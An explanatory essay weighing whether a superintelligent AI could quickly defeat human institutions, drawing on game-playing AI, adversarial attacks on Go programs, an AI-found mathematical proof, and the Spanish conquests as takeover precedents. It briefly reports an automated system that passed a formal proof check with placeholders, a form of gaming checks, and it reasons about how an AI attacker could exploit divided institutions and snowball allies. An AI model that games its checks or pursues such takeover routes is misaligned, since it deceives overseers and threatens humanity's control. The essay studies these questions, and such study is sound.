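# Could a Far Smarter AI Quickly Defeat Human Institutions, and What Would "Solving" Civilisation Mean?

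## The argument from thousands of years of human failure

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet. Several companies say they are trying to build one, and researchers disagree about what would happen if they succeeded. One disagreement is about takeover, in which one or more AIs gain power over humanity that humanity cannot take back. Some writers think a superintelligence could take over soon after it arrives. Others expect armies, courts, markets and governments to hold out far longer, or think intelligence can't do as much as the takeover scenario requires.

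*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will lose control of the AI and die out or lose its power for good. The replacement doctrine is that AI will do much of the work humans do now without overturning the economic and political order. One common argument for something like the replacement view is that people have spent thousands of years on the problem of civilisation without solving it, so a smarter system would not solve it at once either.

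### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. People have worked for thousands of years on the problem of civilisation, that is, on how to live together in large numbers peacefully and well.
2. They have not solved it.
3. Many of them were extremely intelligent, so lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle.
4. A more intelligent system would therefore not solve the problem quickly.
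5. So it would not quickly defeat or manipulate human institutions either.

No one seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, though parts of it are easy to find. The Blaze's *God-tier AI*, an opinion piece, comes close to the first four steps. AI researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps to build an even better one. The piece argues that civilisation is already a system of that kind, running on human cooperation, and that its gains have been "steady and strikingly gradual". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the related point that people grow institutions slowly, through changes in norms and rules, much as they farmed for millennia without understanding biochemistry. If that is right, there may never have been a design problem for a clever designer to solve.

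Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Everyone who has worked on civilisation has had a human brain, and failures within that narrow range of minds are poor evidence about minds far outside it. Long failure also doesn't show that a problem will stay hard. Smallpox killed people for many centuries before Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. But the World Health Assembly could not declare the disease eradicated until 1980, and for much of that time, the obstacle was getting the vaccine to people, not finding out that it worked. The long delay after the discovery is fair evidence for the argument.

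### Whether thinking is the bottleneck

The best-known published defence of steps 3 and 4 is *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by thinking about the existing literature, because the data are not there. Someone has to run experiments, and living cells react at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but a simulation runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check it against the real thing in real time. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery a good deal, but he rules out instant discovery in "the minute, hour, day or year" that such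 an AI appears.

Other parts of the essay are out of date. In 2017 Kelly could find no evidence that AI performance was rising exponentially. METR, a testing organisation, has since tracked the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and Amadori and colleagues give the doubling time as seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. Task length measures output and has grown exponentially, though it is not the universal measure of intelligence that Kelly said was missing. The case against thinkism does not depend on Kelly being right about exponential growth.

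Computer engineers have a formula that makes the case precise. Amdahl's law gives the most one can gain by speeding up only part of a job. If a share $x$ of the time goes on things other than thinking, and thinking becomes $s$ times faster, then the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{x + (1-x)/s}.$$

The factor never exceeds $1/x$, however large $s$ grows. Suppose a school reform takes twenty years, with five to work out what to do and fifteen for children to grow up under the new system. Then $x$ is 0.75, and infinitely fast thought would cut the total to fifteen years.

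But $x$ is not a constant, since someone who thinks better may need fewer trials. Commenters debated this under an essay in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter. One reply, apparently by Lee, said that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket very fast, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader answered that engineers know enough from past data to get a skyscraper right the first time, even with a new design, without first building several that collapse.

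The skyscraper example is fair for engineering but does not carry over well to societies. Structural engineers have a long record of tests on steel and concrete, and steel behaves the same way each time. No one has tested two constitutions on the same country under the same conditions, so $x$ probably stays high for social reform, however intelligent the reformer is.

Politics adds a different kind of delay. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an AI engineer who suggested that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay for it. Unionised water workers fear for their jobs, shop owners do not want the streets dug up, and the finance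 minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices and will fight to keep doing so. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand all these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a more academic paper, applies the same doubt to policy. Some people argue for accepting more climate change in the short term to build a superintelligence that will then fix the climate. The paper concludes that there is too little reason to think an AI able to resolve major human problems is close enough to justify substantial risks of that sort.

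### From solving to defeating

These writers mostly ask whether AI would fix civilisation's problems. Step 5 is about AI defeating people, which is a different achievement, and the definitions need to distinguish the two.

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people act together, such as a court, a market, an army or a legislature. An actor defeats an institution by making it unable to stop what the actor does, and manipulates it by influencing its members or exploiting its rules so that it serves the actor's ends. Solving civilisation means creating a social order that meets some stated standard of success, but people have never agreed on what that standard should be.

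A person who successfully hides income from a tax authority has defeated it, at least for that purpose. A company that gets a helpful exemption written into the tax code has manipulated the system. Tax evaders and lobbyists succeed every year without solving the problem the authority exists to handle. Solving it would mean something like paying for public services fairly and without waste.

Step 5 therefore needs the further premise that whatever makes civilisation hard to solve also makes institutions hard to defeat or manipulate. This is sometimes true. If the knowledge of how a city runs is scattered among thousands of people who have never written it down, an outsider will struggle both to improve the city and to control it. But many of the obstacles on Fukuyama's list hinder only someone who needs broad consent. An attacker does not have to win over the residents, the union and the minister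 all at once. Their quarrels help the attacker, since a divided city is slow to defend itself, and a gang that sells water might well sell other services too. Fukuyama says the machine has "no way of overcoming" these people partly because he pictures it as an adviser.

Lee is more useful here, because he addresses takeover directly. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* breaks the pessimists' case into three claims: that humans are on a path to superhuman AI, that such systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and that nobody knows how to make sure they use it well. Step 5 contradicts the second claim. The replies under the earlier Understanding AI essay offer reasons to reject that claim. Important information is scattered across an organisation, and some of it is tacit, meaning that the workers who have it could not put it into words. If a stranger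 asks a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company is likely to notice and tell the staff to stop talking. Persuasion works best face to face and between people who trust each other, and an AI starts with no friends. One reader also quotes a passage from the essay that describes many AIs competing in an economy not too different from today's, with no single one in charge.

Those reasons are of the right kind because they concern an attacker's difficulties rather than a reformer's, and some of them can be tested by experiment. They don't depend on thousands of years of human failure, so a person could accept all of them and drop steps 1 to 4.

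People in this debate commonly leave the connecting premise unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two human coders check the results for thirty of the speakers. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% had at least one unstated premise behind them. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts.

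### The opposing view

The opposing argument is that intelligence gave humans power over stronger and faster animals, and that nothing suggests its advantages end at the human level. Intelligence here is meant broadly and includes planning, invention, persuasion and cooperation. On this view, a system far above the human level should be able to prevail over humans, whether or not anyone can say beforehand how.

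Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world. The reviewer adds that it is more controversial whether this would mean human extinction.

Sceptics point out that brilliant professors seldom run countries. Their opponents reply that this is the wrong comparison, because the professor and the president are both far more capable than a mouse, and the president's social skill comes from the brain as much as the professor's algebra does.

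Kelly also asks what evidence anyone has that intelligence can go much beyond the human level. The fullest recent reply is Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for AIs working as a collective. It starts from the advantages digital systems have over brains. An operator can copy an AI exactly, memories included, and run as many copies as the hardware allows. More computing power can make each copy think faster, and copies can share what they learn at much higher bandwidth than people can through speech and writing. None of this requires a single mind cleverer than the cleverest human, so Kelly's question is a weaker objection than it first seems.

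The comparison with animals shows that an advantage in intelligence can eventually be decisive, but it doesn't show how quickly. Humans took tens of thousands of years to reach their current position, and spent most of that time slowly accumulating tools and knowledge. The animals they overtook also had no armies, police or AI systems of their own.

### How intelligent a superintelligence has to be

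Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Amadori and colleagues quote a similar definition from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors: AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Neither definition specifies which humans a superintelligence must outperform, or how many of them.

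Genewein and colleagues are much stricter. They reserve the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must do so across virtually all domains of human activity, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because otherwise the experts could win by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

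This definition creates a problem for step 3. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 expert-years, and the definition sets the bar several times higher. People have never assigned a coordinated group of that size to work on civilisation as one problem with one goal. History therefore doesn't show what such a team could achieve, let alone what a superintelligence that outperformed it could.

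The strict definition includes politics and persuasion, since they are domains of human activity, so a system that was brilliant at mathematics but clumsy with people would not qualify. Someone who believes that no AI will ever handle people better than expert humans do is therefore denying that superintelligence in this sense will arrive. The other option for a sceptic is to accept that it will arrive but argue that some tasks are too hard or too slow for any mind.

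Genewein and colleagues accept that there are such tasks. A superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", they write, and they list the limits:

- **Fundamental physics.** Nothing carries information faster than light, and computation costs energy.
- **Real time.** Where simulation is not precise enough, experiments take as long as they take. Economies and societies are among the examples.
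- **Physical manipulation.** Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and building the possible ones takes time and resources.
- **Ignorance.** Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control.
- **Complexity.** Some computations grow too large for any practical computer.
- **Logic.** Some mathematical questions have no computable or provable answer.

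The second item is close to Kelly's view. The fifth resembles a claim in The Blaze that many hard problems are provably intractable and that reasoning can only approximate their solutions. Genewein and colleagues note that the proofs often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do very well in practice. They also warn that the list as a whole does not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

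The limits matter less for defeating institutions than for solving civilisation. Opposing armies are both subject to the speed of light and to imperfect information, and one only has to be better placed than the other to win.

### What "quickly" could mean

Steps 4 and 5 use the word "quickly", but people who make the argument rarely say what they mean by it. It could mean within days, before a legislature can meet, or within a few years, which is about one term of an elected government. It could also mean decades, which would be slow for a coup but very fast for reforming a civilisation.

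Kelly's evidence is good evidence against a timescale of days, because experiments, factories and childhoods all take longer and a superintelligence would have to wait for them too. It is weak evidence against a timescale of decades. Kelly himself expects discovery to speed up significantly, and a system that barely met the strict DeepMind definition would do ten years of a large research field's work in one year. Writers who fear a fast takeover tend to have a timescale between days and decades in mind. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, on the possibility that a lead of "mere months" could prove decisive between rival states.

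Calendar time is a reasonable measure of speed for step 4 but not for step 5, where an attack is quick if it finishes before the institution can respond. Institutions respond at very different speeds. A bank can freeze an account in minutes, while a court may need a year to reach a judgment and a treaty can take ten years to negotiate. A reader commenting on the Understanding AI essay complained that sceptics treat a delay of several years as though it were safety. That complaint is fair if the institution would not notice the attack during those years.

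## Board games and open mathematical problems

The argument from thousands of years of failure depends on the assumption that a problem people have long failed to solve will also take a machine a long time. Board games are a good test of that assumption, because people have played some of them for centuries or longer and programs now outplay the best humans. Games also have an exact definition of "solved", which the debate about civilisation lacks.

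### What it means to solve a game

A game is solved when someone has proved its result under perfect play, which requires more than playing it better than any human. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved what the result would be with perfect play, but nobody knows a strategy that achieves it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of a board. A game of Hex cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that same strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible. The first player therefore wins with perfect play, but the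 proof doesn't show where to put the stones, and on large boards nobody knows.

A game is weakly solved when the result of perfect play from the opening position is known, along with a strategy that secures it. It is strongly solved when the result is known for every position that can arise, including those that only bad play would reach. Noughts and crosses is small enough to be strongly solved. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) points out that reports of a larger game being "solved" usually refer to a weak solution.

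Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, far too many to examine one at a time, so Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta worked backward from the end of the game and forward from the start. Working backward, they computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. These results are exact, because the computer derived each one from results it already had. The finished database covers 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the start until the lines of play they needed reached positions in the database.

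The search could ignore most lines of play, because proving that a player can always hold a draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The team used this kind of reasoning, and removed duplicates, to cut roughly 300 three-move openings to 19. The forward search covered about 10<sup>14</sup> positions, or one in five million. It showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as grandmasters had suspected for decades. This is a weak solution, so the proof does not necessarily show how to win if an opponent blunders.

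The project began in 1989 and stopped in 1996 because the next stage was too big for the computers of the time. When the team started again in 2001, they could redo seven years of database work in a month. Their playing program, Chinook, was already much stronger than any human player by 1996, eleven years before anyone solved the game. Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, had narrowly beaten Chinook in 1992 and withdrawn from the 1994 rematch because of illness.

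Nobody has solved chess or full-size Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 10<sup>47</sup> positions for chess and 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. For Go, the usual figure is about 10<sup>172</sup>. The observable universe has around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so no machine, however intelligent, could solve Go strongly by listing its positions.

### Days of training and centuries of play

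In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. That version had learned partly from records of expert human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to explore likely continuations, and it usually ends up with a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program plays complete games against itself, choosing every move by search. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

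$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how far the estimate $v$ was from the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is smaller when the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ are close to the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The third discourages extreme values of the network's parameters $\theta$. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better move probabilities to train on, and the cycle repeats.

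After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports about 9 hours of training for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. An earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General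 Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), claimed superhuman play within 24 hours in all three games, so some sources still give the shorter figure for Go.

These results show that the assumption does not hold in general. People had played Go for thousands of years without getting near the level that AlphaGo Zero reached in three days. This may be partly because human players learned from each other and shared the same mistakes. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variations more often. In shogi, AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, which goes against shogi theory according to the champion Yoshiharu Habu, quoted in *AlphaZero* (2018).

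But the three days cover only AlphaGo Zero's training, which followed decades of research on game programs, beginning around 1950. During those three days, it played 4.9 million games against itself, about 19 every second. Someone who played two games a day for fifty years would finish 36,500, so AlphaGo Zero had more than 130 such lifetimes of practice. Kelly's claim that thinking cannot replace experiments therefore still holds. AlphaGo Zero's games were its experiments, but they needed almost no resources and it could run thousands at a time.

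AlphaZero did not solve chess either. It lost six games to Stockfish, and nobody has proved how a perfectly played game would end, though most experts think it would be a draw. To win, AlphaZero needed only to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponent.

### Superhuman programs with simple weaknesses

Human players can still beat some superhuman Go programs with the right trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for one that works against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could not read KataGo's internal parameters, but it could run the network on any position to see what KataGo would do.

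The first attack captured few stones and won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. The team blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new attacker induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to rescue it in time. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million steps for each move.

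Amateurs can easily beat the attacking program, even though it beats KataGo. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it without a computer's help against KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by training it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. All three defences stopped or greatly weakened the original attack, but new attackers defeated each of them.

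| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with example positions | Gives KataGo a chance to throw away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with example positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more examples | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
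| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* gives the 81% figure for the newly trained attacker against the nine-round defence, but the same attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched more deeply. Wu told the magazine that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Even so, the attacker used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it was attacking.

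These experiments offer some hope that people could resist a superintelligence, since a much stronger player can have a weakness that a weaker one can exploit. But Tseng's attackers practised against a copy of KataGo that didn't change while they trained. People facing a hostile AI might not have a copy to practise on, and the AI might change after its first defeat.

The same experiments also suggest that institutions can be vulnerable to less capable opponents. A program that loses to amateurs beat the strongest publicly available Go program. Similarly, tax evaders have beaten a tax authority they could not run themselves. Whether an AI could find such a weakness would depend partly on how much it could practise, and no one has a copy of a tax authority for it to practise on.

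### Playing without a queen

Ted Sanders, who doubts that AI will transform the world before 2043, draws a different lesson from AlphaZero. He grants that it would beat all the world's grandmasters working together, but only in a fair fight. His calculation uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

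$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 76%. Sanders rates AlphaZero at roughly 3,500 and a grandmaster at 2,500. He values a pawn at about 200 points, following an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman. A queen is worth about ten pawns, or 2,000 points, so without one AlphaZero would play like someone rated 1,500. The grandmaster would then lead by 1,000 points and have an expected score above 99%.

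The calculation works well for small handicaps. Giving up two pawns should lower a top engine's rating by about 400 points, leaving it well above any human, and in 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after giving him two pawns. But a pawn's value varies with the level of play, and there is no good reason to expect ten pawns to matter ten times as much as one.

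AlphaZero also never trained on games that started without its queen. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will reply well, so when it starts a queen down, it rates nearly every move as losing and has little basis for choosing one that would confuse a human. Volunteers on the open-source Leela Chess Zero project have since trained networks specifically to play with pieces missing. In fast online games, these networks regularly beat grandmasters despite starting without a knight. Sanders's rule predicts that too, since a knight is worth about three pawns and 3,500 minus 600 is still above the highest human rating on record. When the networks start without a queen, they still beat many strong club players in fast games. A player rated 1,500 would not do that, so 1,500 looks too low for an engine trained to play without its queen. Sanders is probably still right about a grandmaster with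 plenty of time to think, because human mistakes do much more damage in fast games than in slow ones.

He is also right that skill can make up for missing resources, but only up to a limit. People can measure that limit in chess, but nobody knows how much intelligence would make up for not having an army. The comparison also understates the risk to the defender in one way. A chess player has to start the game a queen down, but an AI that wanted power could first spend years acquiring money and allies, and choose when to begin.

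Sanders adds that AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning at chess and rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries. He infers that a superintelligence would mostly do what people do, only better and more consistently. That is a fair description of AlphaZero's chess, but the new corner sequences in Go suggest that whether it holds elsewhere depends on how close people already are to the best play, which is hard to judge in politics.

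### An eighty-year-old conjecture

Open mathematical problems are a harder test than games, since nobody knows beforehand whether an answer is within reach. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n - 1$ pairs, and a square grid gives almost $2n$. Erdős found that with carefully chosen spacing, the number of pairs in a grid grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of $n$, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

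On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved Erdős wrong. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that the model constructed families of arrangements that exceed Erdős's ceiling. It used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes. OpenAI had not designed the model for mathematics. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published their own account the same day. One of them, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have backed its publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the top journal in mathematics, if the author had been human.

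A machine succeeded here too, after people had failed for eighty years. According to Park, the best people in the field believed the conjecture, which was false, and no one can prove a false statement, however able they are. The long failure is therefore weaker evidence that the problem was hard.

However, one success does not give a success rate. A model that tries 500 open problems and solves one has still solved that problem, but it is far less reliable than someone who heard only about the success would think. To estimate how quickly AI will solve hard problems in general, one would need a list of all the attempts, including the failures.

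Human experts have read and accepted the argument for the unit distance result. In a formal check, which is stricter, someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. Park describes two attempts at this. In the first, an automated system found that Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory and filled the gap with placeholders that passed the program's checks but proved nothing. In the second, a team completed the formal proof by assuming the two deepest theorems it depends on. Mathematicians have long accepted both theorems, but the computer has confirmed only that the result follows if they are true.

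Park argues for more public money for mathematics, so he has a reason to stress the human contribution. His account of the first attempt is still a useful warning, because an automated system produced something that passed the test without serving the test's purpose, even in mathematics, where the standard of success is clearer than almost anywhere else.

### Rules, trials and a test of success

Chess, Go and the unit distance problem all have fixed rules, a clear test of success and trials that take few resources, which helps explain why machines could progress so fast.

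Epstein defines a board game by its starting position, the legal moves, the positions that end the game and the result of each. Both players see the whole board, and every move has one outcome, known in advance. A program with these rules can simulate the game perfectly. It can play a million simulated games, and what it learns from them will hold on a real board.

Not all of these conditions are essential. Programs have beaten professional poker players, who hide their cards, and Tseng and colleagues mention a method that copes with Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. So an institution is not safe just because outsiders can't see everything that happens inside it. A bigger difference is that people can change an institution's rules during play. A company that finds a loophole in the tax code may benefit from it for only a year before the legislature closes it.

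Social reform and games differ most in their trials. Nearly all the work of learning Go is computation, so $x$ in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that faster computing can't speed up, is close to zero. For social reform it is large. Simulated trials might not reduce it much, because societies may be chaotic systems, in which small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless.

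A reformer also lacks an agreed measure of success. AlphaGo Zero learned from a single number at the end of each game, and the mathematicians who checked the Erdős result agreed on what would count as a proof. People have not agreed on how to score a society, so a machine cannot learn to improve one through practice. This disagreement is one reason planners call social problems "wicked".

An attacker's position is closer to that of a Go program, because the attacker can tell whether it succeeded by whether anyone stopped it. It can also repeat some kinds of attack cheaply. A fraudster can send ten thousand emails, see which wording works and send better ones the next day, at almost no risk. A coup is harder to retry, because a failed one usually leaves the plotters in prison and the government on its guard.

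## The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires

In 1521 and 1533, small groups of Spaniards with local allies captured the capitals of the two largest empires in the Americas. Neither group had worked out how to govern millions of people well or could practise beforehand on the empire it attacked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made the conquests a standard example in the debate about AI with *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He argues that modest advantages were enough to defeat a civilisation. Whether he is right depends on why the Spaniards won, and historians disagree about that.

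### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 men. He had left Cuba without the governor's permission, which made him legally a traitor, and he scuttled his ships so that his men could not turn back. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake.

His most important allies were the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had held off the Aztecs for decades. *Native conquistadors* (2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, describes how the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519 and then joined them. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country.

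Cortés reached Tenochtitlan in November 1519. By his own account, he took the emperor Moctezuma prisoner a week later and ruled through him for more than five months. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) gives good reasons to doubt this. The Spaniards had one translator and relied on the city for every meal, and Cortés sent no one news of the capture. He also had a legal motive for the story, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted freely or were won in a just war. Townsend thinks Cortés was a guest until about April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest him. In her view, he put Moctezuma in irons only then, when he had little left to lose.

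Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the uprising. In mid-1520, the Spaniards fled by night along the causeways, losing 400 to 600 men and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. If Tlaxcala had then turned the survivors away, the expedition would probably have ended.

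Smallpox reached central Mexico that year and killed people on both sides, including Moctezuma's successor. In May 1521, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan again. According to Kokotajlo, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats built for the lake, and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of the army. The city fell in August, 28 months after Cortés landed.

### Peru, 1532 to 1572

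Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168 by Kokotajlo's count, and faced a larger empire. Smallpox had spread overland ahead of him, killing the emperor Huayna Capac around 1526 and then his heir. Two of Huayna Capac's other sons fought a civil war over the throne, and Pizarro arrived in 1532, just after one of them, Atahualpa, had won. Atahualpa let the Spaniards through his defences and came to meet them with an unarmed retinue. The Spaniards killed the retinue, took him hostage, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. They then took the capital, Cuzco, with help from some of the Inca generals.

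The Spaniards' puppet emperor, Manco Inca, escaped in 1536 and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Incas were learning fast by then. Jason Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), a review of eight recent books, mentions that they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The conquerors also fought a civil war, and they didn't take the last Inca stronghold, Vilcabamba, until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

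### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering colleagues who thought that an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors won without coming close to that level of strength. They had a tiny share of the region's resources, knew little about the region when they arrived and quarrelled constantly.

Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered but denies that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had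 happened to the Aztecs.

Kokotajlo adds a third case because the first two might seem to be luck. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had no help from plague or civil war, and his opponents also had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannon than he did.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. People obey the claimant they expect others to obey, so each victory brings in new allies for the next battle. Someone in the discussion afterwards compared this to an epidemic. Once each victory brings in more fighters than are lost, the final size of the conquest depends more on how many people can be recruited than on the size of the initial advantage. That would explain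 how 500 men could become an army of at least 80,000 without each Spaniard being able to fight thousands of Aztecs.

Kokotajlo based his original post on Wikipedia articles. He then published predictions, read a 1,400-page history by William Prescott and scored himself in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, partly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. Townsend disputes this account of Cortés's rule. The alliance with Tlaxcala is better evidence for Kokotajlo's view, since Cortés made it months before anyone in central Mexico caught smallpox. Prescott wrote in the nineteenth century and treated Europeans as the main actors and everyone else as secondary, which is why Dyck, in a review, wants to escape his influence. Kokotajlo later read more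 recent books and still stands by his post.

### Disease, allies and steel

Matthew Barnett made the best-known objection in the comments on the Alignment Forum version of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argued that the empires fell mainly to diseases to which their people had no immunity. He quoted an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. If so, the conquests show what a pandemic can do and provide little evidence about small advantages in skill.

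Kokotajlo replied that the conquests would still be remarkable even if disease had reduced an empire's strength by 90%. A force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would then have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that strength does not fall in proportion to population, because a state that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command and may be unable to organise the survivors.

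Kokotajlo later put the deaths at the time nearer to half and compared them with the Black Death. He predicted that the Black Death had not let small bands of outsiders take over European kingdoms. This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because no band landed in Europe during the plague with horses and steel that its opponents lacked.

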